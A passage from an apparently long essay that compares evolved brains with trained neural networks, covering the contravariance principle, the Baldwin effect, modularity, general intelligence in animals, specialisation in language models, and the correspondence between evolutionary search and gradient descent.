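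The neocortex and the DVR did not evolve fully independently, however. The third *Science* study found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how the neocortex or DVR develops. The inhibitory neurons in the two structures are also similar, probably through common descent. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* notes that researchers still disagree about how the parts of the pallium correspond across species. The experts Quanta Magazine interviewed about the new studies did not agree on whether Karten or Puelles had been closer to the truth.

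Octopuses are a harder test because their nervous systems evolved much more separately from those of crows and monkeys. They solve puzzles and unscrew jar lids, but about two-thirds of their neurons lie outside the central nervous system, many in the arms. The neurobiologist Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain, but beyond the vertebrates "it's a wild west". Gogola and colleagues see more similarity, since cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) have structures analogous to the vertebrate cortex and thalamus. Until researchers know more about octopus circuits, the similarity between crows and monkeys could be a feature of intelligence in general or only of intelligent vertebrates.

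### Why harder tasks might leave fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, offer a reason to expect convergence. They call task A harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the sets of systems that solve each task, then

$$S_A \subseteq S_B$$

and A cannot have more solutions than B. Many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, while far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories. Two systems that both succeed with the photographs are therefore more likely to work in similar ways, even if one is a network and the other is a monkey's brain. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle, because the number of solutions falls as difficulty rises.

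Their main evidence is that networks trained to sort photographs, without any brain data, can predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Researchers used only a linear formula to convert the network's activity into predictions, and found that later layers best matched later visual areas. Untrained networks and mismatched layers did worse, as did an ideal model that was given the category of every object instead of computing it from the image.

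Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology. It also concerns only the number of solutions, and a few solutions can still be very different from one another. In the lobster simulations, for example, each row of the table above is a harder task than the row before, by Cao and Yamins's definition. The number of successful circuits fell from about four million to a few hundred, but most connection strengths in those few hundred still covered their full range.

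Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that hard tasks make networks alike under certain conditions. They distinguish two kinds of similarity. Two networks are weakly aligned at some layer if a linear formula converts one network's activity into the other's. The networks are strongly aligned if their individual neurons match one to one, apart from a change of scale.

Let $d$ be the number of neurons in a layer of the first network, and $m$ the smallest number whose nonlinear responses the task requires. If the networks are weakly aligned at this layer and the next, and some technical conditions hold, then

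$$\text{share of neurons with a match} \geq \frac{m}{d}$$

If the task requires 80 neurons in a layer of 100, at least 80 of them have a counterpart in the other network. The proof relies on each neuron's nonlinear function. A common choice outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, which puts a kink in the neuron's response at zero. A linear formula can stretch and mix signals, but it cannot remove a kink. If the neurons did not match, the kinks would be in different places and the next layer could not be weakly aligned.

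A further theorem shows that if two networks are similar at the final layer, their earlier layers are similar too. It applies to "minimal" networks, roughly those in which no neuron's contribution can be replaced by those of others in its layer, and it excludes certain very rare combinations of weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks. They leave open whether real brains and learning meet these conditions. Minimality is a strong assumption, since brains often keep working after losing some neurons and engineers can often remove many weights from a trained network with little effect.

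Species can also share a structure because they inherited it, even if the task doesn't require it. Cao and Yamins point out that a task may have several good solutions of which only one happened to evolve, and later species may have kept it. A structure found in every mammal could therefore be the only good solution or just the one their common ancestor had.

Limited resources can narrow the range of circuits that would work, even when a task is fairly simple. Cao and Yamins mention a small and apparently near-optimal circuit that fruit flies use to navigate. The motion circuit may be another example, if Borst is right that it saves cells and energy.

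### What AI took from neuroscience

If circuits contained general principles that were easy to recognise, AI researchers should have benefited from copying them. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, examines two of the best-known cases and concludes that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

The first case is the convolutional network, which dominated computer vision for years. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version, published in 1980, on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats. Hubel and Wiesel had found cells that respond to light in one small region of the visual field. A convolutional network likewise processes small patches of an image, but it applies the same filter to every patch. A 5-by-5-pixel filter has 25 weights and fits into a 100-by-100-pixel image in 9,216 positions.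 A separate filter for each position would require 230,400 weights instead of 25.

Hubel and Wiesel's data contradicted the assumption behind this saving, that the detectors are copies of one another. The cells they recorded responded to regions that varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, and some cells responded to both eyes while others responded to only one. Fukushima kept the idea of local detectors but ignored this variation, which made the networks much easier to train.

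The second case is temporal-difference learning, an important method in reinforcement learning. It adjusts each prediction of future reward toward the prediction that follows. Suppose an animal expects a reward of 0.2 when it hears a bell and 0.6 when it then sees a light. The second prediction is higher by 0.4, so with a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction for the bell rises from 0.2 to 0.4 before any food arrives.

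Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed temporal-difference learning, were interested in animal learning and published models of it in 1981 and 1990. Gershman notes that both publications drew on largely the same experiments, but only the 1990 one used temporal-difference learning. If the animal data had been enough to suggest the method, Sutton and Barto could have found it by 1981. They found it by working out the structure of the engineering problem. The evidence that dopamine neurons signal a similar prediction error came later still.

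Gershman therefore recommends looking for convergence instead of inspiration. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists then find signs of it in the brain, the method is probably on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. Gershman considers such convergence a useful clue, but neither necessary nor sufficient. Language models show that it is not necessary. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter, describes the transformer, the design behind most language models, as surprisingly powerful and very unlike a brain.

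Convergence is also weaker evidence when the engineers started with an idea from the brain. Convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex partly because Fukushima borrowed from it, so their success at predicting brain activity might come from the borrowed design rather than the difficulty of the task. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones of the same design should separate the two explanations, but researchers disagree about the result. Cao and Yamins report that training makes a significant difference, while Gershman cites work in which trained models did only slightly better. Temporal-difference learning is a cleaner example of convergence, because Sutton and Barto developed it before anyone had found the matching signal in the brain.

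### Where the argument applies

The argument fits circuits that depend closely on a particular body or habitat, such as those behind the lobster's stomach rhythm and the deer mouse's escape. In *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics*, Barsotti, Correia and Cardona (2021) expect it to fit circuits that coordinate movement too, because a squid, a fish and a fly have such different bodies. They think the circuits that choose an action, or calculate the direction of prey, may be much more alike across species. For example, the same neuron controls backward movement in the fruit-fly larva, which has no legs, and in the adult, which has six.

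The argument is much weaker for circuits that handle problems shared by animals with different bodies and ways of life, such as detecting motion, recognising objects or remembering something for a few seconds. Even then, the computation is usually what generalises, while the cell types and the placement of connections vary. A shared way of detecting motion is a principle of vision rather than of intelligence as a whole. Working memory is more relevant to intelligence because reasoning and planning depend on it.

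A circuit's position in the brain does not reliably show which group it belongs to. In a comparison of retinas from 17 species, which The Transmitter describes, the light receptors differed least between species, and the cells that send complex features to the brain differed most. One might have expected the receptors to vary most, since they are nearest the outside world. Most of the changes were in the proportions of cell types, with few types appearing or disappearing.

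Researchers can separate local adaptations from general principles only by comparing species. Comparing close relatives from different habitats, such as the two deer mice, shows what a niche has changed, while comparing distant species with similar abilities shows what may be common to any good solution. Barsotti and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by first mapping the visual circuits of squid and octopuses. Features shared by these relatives would be the baseline, and any further resemblance to insects or mice could then indicate convergence. According to The Transmitter, nobody yet knows how many species, or which ones, researchers would need to compare before calling a circuit's function general.

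## How flexible learners arise from specialised parts

Selection favours only traits that help organisms in the conditions they actually meet, so it seems unlikely to produce a general ability to cope with new problems. Such an ability is more likely to evolve when conditions keep changing. In the earlier finch example, the longer beak took about 90 generations to spread through most of the population. If the food supply changes every ten generations, selection will reverse long before the longer beak has spread that far.

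Selection can favour the ability to learn when conditions change from year to year, because learning can respond within a single lifetime. Suppose wet and dry years alternate. Finches born with a taste for wet-year food leave 1.2 offspring each in a wet year and 0.8 in a dry one, so over two years their numbers change by a factor of 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Finches that have to learn what to eat lose some time and leave 1.1 offspring each in any year. That is fewer than a specialist leaves in its good year, but over two years the learners' numbers grow by a factor of 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

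Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, expect the same division. Selection should favour an inherited solution when a problem recurs predictably over many generations, because such a solution is fast and reliable. General ability should evolve where the physical or social environment is unpredictable. But unpredictability may produce only a little flexibility. In a commentary on their review, Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina point out that varied environments also favour much simpler ways of adjusting, which exist even in bryozoans, small colonial sea animals. An inherited rule for switching between two responses helps an organism in a changing world, but it doesn't enable the organism to learn a new response.

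### How learning can guide evolution

Learning can also help evolution find a solution when the environment stays the same. James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and biologists call it the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated it with a simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Each simulated organism has a network with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations is useful. A network with 19 correct connections is no more useful than one with none, so selection cannot favour partial solutions.

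Each connection has its own gene, which can make the connection present, make it absent, or leave it open to learning. An organism tries random settings for its open connections and keeps them if they produce the useful network. Its offspring inherit its genes but not the settings it learned.

Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the numbers. The population has 1,000 organisms, and each can make up to 1,000 attempts in its lifetime. At the start, each gene has a 50% chance of being open, a 25% chance of being correctly fixed and a 25% chance of being wrongly fixed. One wrong gene makes success impossible. The probability that an organism has none is

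$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.003$$

so about three of the 1,000 organisms have a chance. If every gene were fixed at random, the probability of a correct genome would be $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million.

Those three organisms still have to find the useful network. Each has about 13 open genes on average. A random setting of 13 connections has a 1 in 8,192 chance of being right, so an organism with 13 open genes has about a 1 in 9 chance of finding the network in 1,000 attempts.

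Organisms that succeed sooner have higher fitness. If an organism succeeds on attempt $i$, its fitness is

$$F = 1 + 19 \times \frac{1000-i}{1000}$$

An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. Harvey calculated the expected fitness of organisms with no wrong genes:

| Open genes | Expected fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.29 |
| 13 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 7.87 |
| 8 | 15.23 |
| 5 | 19.39 |
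| 1 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 20.00 |

These values let selection improve the organisms gradually. An organism with 10 open genes has nearly four times the expected fitness of one with 13, because it has fewer connections to guess. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

When Harvey repeated the simulation, highly successful organisms typically appeared between generations 5 and 15, after the population had produced only about 5,000 to 15,000 organisms. Within about ten more generations, at least half of the population's genes usually came from the first such organism.

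Without learning, Hinton and Nowlan's simulated populations never solved the problem. Even if a perfect organism had appeared, mating with an ordinary one would probably have broken up its combination of genes. Learning lets offspring succeed even when their genes leave some connections unset, so the advantage can spread.

The slope becomes almost flat near the top. Setting the last open gene correctly raises fitness by only 0.2%, because an organism can guess one connection almost immediately. In Harvey's 20 runs, between 6% and 20% of genes were still open after 500 generations, mostly because genetic drift outweighed such weak selection. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, found that simulated networks evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning. The flat top of the slope suggests why too much learning slows evolution. If every organism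 soon learns the solution, better genes add little fitness.

The simulation is limited evidence about flexible intelligence because its environment never changes and selection gradually replaces learning with fixed connections. Hinton and Nowlan also accept that unpredictable environments favour learning, but they distinguish that argument from the Baldwin effect. They acknowledge that their all-or-nothing problem is extreme, and that the effect matters little if evolution can already improve organisms step by step without learning.

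The simulation shows that learning can help selection reach networks it would otherwise almost never find. But even a very flexible learner needs some built-in signal of success. The organisms in the simulation have to recognise the useful network when they find it, and Hinton and Nowlan note that this ability must have evolved before learning could guide evolution.

### Changing goals with shared parts

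The way an environment changes also affects what evolves. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simple logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to detect when the first two inputs differed from each other and so did the last two. The other was to detect when the inputs in either pair differed. Both goals require comparing the inputs within each pair, but they combine the results differently.

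When the goal stayed fixed, the evolved circuits usually had no clearly separate parts. When the two goals kept alternating, modular circuits evolved, with one part for each comparison and another to combine the results, so a change of goal required only a small change to the circuit. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later examined the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Evolution can also be much faster with changing goals than with a constant one, provided the goals share the same sub-problems.

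Modular circuits can also evolve when goals stay the same. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) selected networks for good performance and low connection costs. These networks became more modular, and adapted more readily, than networks selected for performance alone. A modular brain therefore does not prove that an animal's ancestors lived in a changing environment.

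Being able to switch between familiar goals is also different from being ready for new ones. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, simulated networks of genes that regulate one another as an organism develops. The paper illustrates the results as insect-like bodies with four features, such as front wings and antennae, each with two useful forms. The researchers defined a family of eight target bodies, selected for only three of them in turn, then checked which bodies the evolved networks tended to produce from random starting states.

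The result depended on how often the target changed:

- When it changed every two generations, the networks produced a single compromise body that matched none of the three targets.
- When it changed every 4 million generations, they produced only the first target.
- When it changed every 40,000 generations, they produced all three targets and, less often, three other members of the family.

Evolution did not produce all eight bodies at any rate of change. With moderately frequent changes, it at first improved the networks' match to both the three selected targets and the whole family. Later, the match to the selected targets kept improving while the match to the whole family got worse. In machine learning this is called overfitting, which means that a system learns the details of its examples at the expense of the general pattern.

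Kouvaris and colleagues then tried remedies that engineers use against overfitting. Adding random noise to the targets and penalising strong connections each helped slightly. A penalty that favoured fewer connections worked much better, and networks evolved under it produced all eight bodies. A network with many connections can record which features happened to occur together in the three targets. With fewer connections, the networks learned the useful forms of each feature and could combine them freely.

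The new bodies were still combinations of familiar features, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that the networks could produce a useful fifth feature. The penalty worked because it suited a world in which the features varied independently. Making it too strong prevented the networks from learning anything useful. Evolution can therefore prepare a population for some conditions it has never met, if those conditions share structure with past ones and the population has a suitable inductive bias.

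### The evidence for general intelligence in animals

If evolution often produces general ability, some animals should be good at many kinds of task. Humans who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, called *g*, typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores. Researchers have looked for a similar factor in other species.

The evidence that Burkart and colleagues reviewed is strongest for mice. Researchers gave mice up to eight tasks, such as navigating mazes and telling smells apart, and *g* usually explained 30% to 40% of the variation in their scores. Mice with a higher *g* also tended to have better working memory and attention, and did better on tests of reasoning. One study of 43 mice found that fear, general activity and physical abilities did not explain *g*, although *g* was related to how much the mice explored.

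The results for apes are mixed. A study of 99 chimpanzees found a general factor and estimated that genetic differences explained about half the variation in it. An earlier study of 106 chimpanzees, using similar tasks, found no such factor. But it also found none in 105 two-year-old children, so these tasks may be a poor way to detect general intelligence.

Comparisons between species give stronger results. Across 62 primate species, one factor explained 65% of the variation in five behaviours, including innovation, tool use and social learning. Species with larger brains tended to score higher. But studies that analysed individuals from several species together found little sign of a general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that these studies tested too few animals from species that were too similar. Flaim and Blaisdell's *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba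 livia)* (2024) reports a general factor in pigeons, which are often used in learning experiments.

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities and found an average of 0.185, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With a correlation of that size, an animal's score on one task explains only about 3% of the variation in scores on another. The researchers consider this relatively weak support for general intelligence.

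These findings conflict less than they seem to. If an animal takes $k$ tests, and every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$, the first factor in a principal component analysis (a common way of finding *g*) explains this share of the variation:

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If eight tests correlate with each other at 0.185, the general factor explains 29% of the variation, close to the usual result for mice. It would explain 12.5% even if the tests were unrelated. A general factor can therefore explain 30% of the variation when individual abilities are only weakly related.

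Researchers also disagree about what such a factor means. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction rather than a cognitive trait. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, make a similar objection. Separate abilities could become correlated by helping one another during development, for instance if better attention improves memory, which in turn improves problem-solving. Burkart and colleagues discuss a model of this kind, in which the general factor comes from several interacting processes.

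Another problem with using *g* to judge an animal's generality is that *g* describes differences within a population, not the breadth of any one individual, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains. A group of highly intelligent crows with equal ability would have no *g* factor, because their scores would not vary. A *g* factor could also appear in animals that differ consistently on a few simple tasks, even if none of them could learn anything else.

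Buskell and Halina also doubt that general intelligence is a single thing. They cite studies of grackles and New Caledonian crows in which behavioural flexibility was unrelated to problem-solving ability or brain size. They also mention octopuses, which solve problems but are rarely social, as a possible counterexample to Burkart and colleagues' view that general intelligence evolved largely through social learning.

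Evidence about how animals acquire their skills is more relevant to the argument from evolution to narrow AI. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not. The chimpanzees have learned this skill, although it looks like a built-in specialisation. Burkart and colleagues call automatic skills that are learned "secondary modules", to distinguish them from skills that evolved directly.

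Narrow inherited tendencies can make general learning more effective. For example, animals more readily associate nausea with something they tasted earlier than with something they heard. This bias would mislead them if sounds caused nausea, but in the real world it saves them from considering every recent event as a possible cause.

### Specialised parts in trained networks

Gradient descent also produces specialised parts. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a single network on 20 tasks that resembled those in animal experiments and required skills such as remembering, comparing and deciding. Groups of the network's neurons specialised in different mental operations, and tasks that needed the same operation could share a group.

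In 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained networks to recognise both faces and objects. The networks developed largely separate systems for the two tasks without being instructed to, and these specialised parts helped them do both. Networks trained on only one task were poor at the other.

Language models can contain much narrower parts. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several models did simple arithmetic with many rules of thumb rather than a single general procedure. Each neuron involved recognised a limited pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and made matching answers more likely. Together, these neurons usually produced the right answer.

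In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added two numbers, one pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. One component handled only sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, but the model also used it outside ordinary sums, for instance when predicting the publication year of a journal volume.

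Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for specialisation among slightly altered copies of a whole language model. They made small random changes to all the weights of pretrained models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. These changes rarely improved performance in the smallest models, but they helped more often as the models got larger.

Gan and Isola tested 500 altered copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that the improvements were specialised, since copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others. They measured specialisation by ranking the copies on each task and subtracting the average correlation between the rankings from 1. A result near 0 means the same copies do best on every task, and a result near 1 means that success on one task does little to predict success on another.

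Copies of larger models showed less of a general factor, even though the larger models performed better overall. As with *g* in animals, weak correlations between tasks do not show that each individual has only narrow abilities.

For each task, Gan and Isola also tested many altered copies on examples, kept the best (usually 50) and had them vote on the answers. This mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training that used the same amount of computation, although running 50 copies takes more computation for each answer. Some of the gain came from better formatting, not better reasoning. The copies in each vote were all chosen for the same task, so the result does not show that specialists in different tasks combine into a generalist.

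A smaller experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that the variety comes from broad training data, which makes the trained network a more versatile starting point. They used the same method to train simple networks to continue either several kinds of curve or only straight lines, then made small random changes to the weights. Altered versions of the networks trained on several kinds of curve continued a curve in many different ways, while those trained only on straight lines all behaved much alike.

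### When narrow parts make the whole narrow

A system made of narrow parts can be narrow or flexible, depending largely on how the parts work together. If each part stores the answers to a limited set of problems, the system can solve only those problems. A model that does arithmetic with many rules of thumb may fail on numbers that none of the rules cover, even if it is accurate on all the usual numbers.

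Parts that can be recombined produce many more combinations than there are parts to learn. Four features with two forms each give 16 possible bodies, but only eight forms to learn. In simulations by Kouvaris and colleagues, the overfitted networks were exposed to the same features as the sparse ones but mostly reproduced combinations they had already encountered. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015) argues more generally that cognition is clever because of how its parts are organised, not because each part is clever.

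Some parts also perform a fixed operation on an unlimited range of inputs. The induction circuit described earlier, for example, can continue a repeated name even if that name never appeared in the training data. It contributes to in-context learning, which resembles an animal's learning within its lifetime. Researchers therefore cannot judge a model's flexibility just by finding narrow circuits in it. They also need to test whether those circuits still work together on unfamiliar inputs and in new combinations.

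## When evolutionary search is equivalent to gradient descent

In the argument from evolution to narrow AI, gradient descent and natural selection count as the same kind of blind process. Keeping the better random changes can, on average, move a system in the direction gradient descent would have taken, even though gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight and mutations are random. Researchers have proved this for several simplified forms of evolution, and the proofs show which conditions it depends on.

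### Lande's equation

Biologists already describe some evolution as movement up a slope. Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, derived an equation for traits such as body size, which vary continuously and depend on many genes. Lande (2011), in *Theoretical Population Biology*, gives the version for several traits at once:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\, \nabla \ln \bar{W}$$

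Here $\bar{z}$ is the list of average trait values in a population, $\Delta\bar{z}$ is its change over one generation, and $\bar{W}$ is the population's mean fitness. The selection gradient, $\nabla \ln \bar{W}$, lists how steeply the logarithm of mean fitness rises with each trait's average. $G$ is the genetic covariance matrix, a table of the population's heritable variation. Its diagonal entries show how much each trait varies, and the other entries show how much pairs of traits vary together, for instance because the same genes affect both.

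Suppose that beak length and beak depth each have a heritable variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and that selection favours longer beaks but is indifferent to depth:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

Beaks get deeper as well as longer, although depth does not affect fitness. The population still moves uphill in fitness, but not in the steepest direction. A trait with no heritable variation would not change at all, however strongly it affected fitness.

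Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a learning rate. Here $G$ acts as the learning rate, with a different rate for each direction. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) therefore calls the equation "literally gradient ascent".

The derivation for a single trait shows where the slope comes from. Let $P$ be the trait's total variance, including variation that offspring do not inherit.

1. Fitter individuals leave more offspring. Weighting each individual by its fitness therefore shifts the average trait by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness.
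2. If the trait follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, this shift equals $P$ times the slope of log mean fitness.
3. Offspring inherit only a fraction $G/P$ of the shift, so the average changes by $G$ times the slope.

Differences in reproduction thus contain the information that a programmer would get from calculus. The resemblance is especially close when fitness also follows a bell-shaped curve around some best value. *Analytical results for directional and quadratic selection gradients for log‐linear models* explains that the slope is then proportional to the distance from the best value, as it is for a squared-error loss. Suppose the best beak length is 10 mm, the fitness curve has a variance of 9, and the population averages 8 mm with a total variance of 1, half of it heritable. The slope is 2/(9 + 1) = 0.2, so the average rises by 0.1 mm. In the next generation it rises by 0.095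 mm, and the steps keep shrinking as the average nears the optimum, as they did in the one-weight network.

Selection can resemble methods more sophisticated than gradient descent. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection (2019)* follows a normally distributed population as selection reduces its variation, fastest in the directions where fitness curves most sharply. Over a long period, the population's total change approaches a step of Newton's method, which uses curvature to jump straight to the top of a quadratic hill.

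In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) expresses natural selection, gradient descent, Newton's method and Bayesian updating in a single form. Each update is a slope multiplied by a matrix, plus a bias and some noise. Frank acknowledges that the formula is only a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. The fact that two processes fit this form is therefore weak evidence that they have the same abilities or limits.

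### Random mutation of a single network

Whitelam and colleagues proved a more specific result about neural networks. Their procedure needs only one network, with weights $x$ and loss $U(x)$, and repeats three steps:

1. Add an independent random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$.
2. Measure the resulting change in the loss, $\Delta U$.
3. Keep the mutation with probability $\min(1, e^{-\beta \Delta U})$, and otherwise restore the old weights.

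The procedure always keeps a mutation that lowers the loss and sometimes keeps one that raises it. A larger $\beta$ makes it stricter. For small mutations, the average change per step is

$$\langle \Delta x \rangle = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\, \nabla U$$

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. Individual steps also contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each weight.

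The reason becomes clear if one pairs each mutation $\epsilon$ with its opposite, $-\epsilon$, which is equally likely. Over a short distance the loss is nearly a straight slope, so if $\epsilon$ lowers the loss by $d$, then $-\epsilon$ raises it by about $d$. The procedure always keeps $\epsilon$, and keeps $-\epsilon$ with probability $e^{-\beta d} \approx 1 - \beta d$. The average movement from the pair is

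$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\epsilon - (1-\beta d)\,\epsilon\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta d\,\epsilon$$

Mutations that lower the loss more therefore contribute more to the average. Since $d = -\epsilon \cdot \nabla U$ and the random changes to different weights are independent, averaging over all possible mutations gives $-(\beta\sigma^2/2)\nabla U$.

Suppose a weight $x$ has loss $x^2/2$ and starts at $x = 2$, where the slope is 2. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives an average movement of −0.01 per step, while the noise is about 0.1. In a single step, the weight has a 50% chance of moving toward the minimum, a 43% chance of moving away and a 7% chance of staying put, so you can learn almost nothing about the slope from one step. But if 10,000 copies of the network each take one step, the noise in their average movement is only about 0.001, which makes the downhill movement easy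 to see.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 90 weights, individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. The average of 100 runs also matched gradient descent in a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 adjustable numbers. These tests kept only mutations that did not increase the loss, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$. The average step is then

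$$\langle \Delta x \rangle = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, \frac{\nabla U}{|\nabla U|}$$

Dividing by the gradient's length means that only its direction affects the average step. In the one-weight example, the average step would be about −0.04 whether the slope was steep or gentle.

Whitelam and colleagues conclude that when the correspondence holds, the two methods produce the same networks, which will do equally well on new data. Their conclusion supports the claim that gradient descent is as blind as a simple kind of evolution. But it gives no reason to expect narrow networks, because the proof applies to any smooth loss, whether a low loss requires one narrow skill or many.

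Grimmer objects that the acceptance rule comes from physics, where $\beta$ is the inverse of temperature, and not from population genetics. Lande's work provides a partial answer. In the long run, Whitelam and colleagues' procedure visits each set of weights with a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta U}$. In the one-weight example, the weight keeps fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Lande found that genetic drift also makes a population's average traits fluctuate, and that the probability of each set of averages is proportional to $\bar{W}^{2N_e}$, where $N_e$ is the effective population size. If the loss $U$ is $-\ln\bar{W}$, this equals $e^{-2N_e U}$. A larger population therefore has the same long-run effect as a stricter acceptance rule.

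*Geometric Learning Dynamics* (Vanchurin, 2025) connects the two models more directly. It uses a smoother acceptance rule, which keeps about half of the mutations that make no difference. For small mutations, the average change is the slope multiplied by the covariance matrix of the mutations, as in Lande's equation.

### Evolution strategies and the smoothed objective

Evolution strategies (ES) use a whole cloud of mutants to decide on each step. Let $\theta$ be the current weights, $v_i$ the mutation that produces mutant $i$, and $r_i$ that mutant's score. With $N$ mutants, the estimated gradient is

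$$g = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, r_i$$

The algorithm then moves the weights by a learning rate times $g$.

This estimate follows the slope of the cloud's average score, $J(\theta)$, rather than the slope of the score at the cloud's centre. Moving the centre slightly toward a mutant makes mutants in that direction more likely, in proportion to $v/\sigma^2$. Weighting these changes by the scores gives the change in the average score. Averaging smooths out details of the landscape that are smaller than the cloud.

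Suppose the score is 0 when a single weight is negative and 1 otherwise. At a weight of −0.1, the gradient is zero, so gradient descent cannot move. With $\sigma = 0.1$, about 16% of mutants have a weight above zero and score 1, and the slope of the average score is about 2.4. ES can follow this slope, which is why Sarkar and colleagues can use it on systems whose scores change in jumps. Lande's equation also uses the average fitness of a varied population, so it also describes movement on a smoothed landscape.

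ES drew wide attention in 2017, when Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that it could rival gradient-based reinforcement learning on video games and simulated robots. Many researchers had thought that evolutionary methods would fail on networks with so many weights. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, investigated why ES worked. They trained a network with about 3.27 million weights to recognise handwritten digits, a task on which they could also calculate the true gradient. They used 10,000 mutants per update and $\sigma = 0.002$.

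The correlation between the ES estimate and the true gradient was only 3.9%. Yet after 2,000 updates the network classified 96.99% of test images correctly, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent. Errors in the estimate are random and largely cancel over many updates, while the small correct part accumulates. Ordinary training also works despite a lot of noise. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 39% between gradients calculated from two different random batches of 50 images.

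Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to gradient descent until its updates correlated with the true gradient as closely as those of ES did. The two learning curves were almost identical, including most of their small fluctuations. With small mutations, ES on this task was in effect gradient descent with extra noise.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed that ES with larger mutations behaves differently from finite differences, a standard method that estimates a slope from tiny changes to the weights. One test landscape was a hill with a hole at the top, where the score was zero. With larger mutations ($\sigma = 0.16$), ES centred its cloud of mutants in the hole, because most of them then landed on the high ground around it. With smaller mutations ($\sigma = 0.002$), it stopped at the edge of the hole, as finite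 differences did.

Neither behaviour was always better. A wide cloud could cross a flat gap to reach higher ground, and it stayed where it was if there was no higher ground on the other side. But on a ridge that rose as it narrowed, the wide cloud got stuck while finite differences reached the end.

Lehman and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated walking robot controlled by a network with about 167,000 weights. They trained networks to about the same score with evolution strategies (ES), a genetic algorithm and a gradient-based method, then randomly changed the weights. The ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others, because ES had selected for the average score of many randomly changed copies of a network.

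Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* that this distinction fades in large networks. When many weights change at random together, nearly all mutations have almost the same length, so they lie close to the surface of a sphere. Raisbeck and colleagues prove that ES and a version of finite differences using the same mutations then give nearly the same estimate of the gradient.

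But both estimates match the true gradient only if $\sigma$ is small, as Raisbeck and colleagues note. The total length of a mutation is much greater than $\sigma$. In the digit network, it was about 3.6, or 1,800 times $\sigma$. The proof does not contradict the walking-robot result, because neither of the other methods in that experiment used finite differences with mutations as large as those of ES. The gradient-based method did not mutate the weights, and the genetic algorithm used much smaller mutations.

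### Where the equivalence fails

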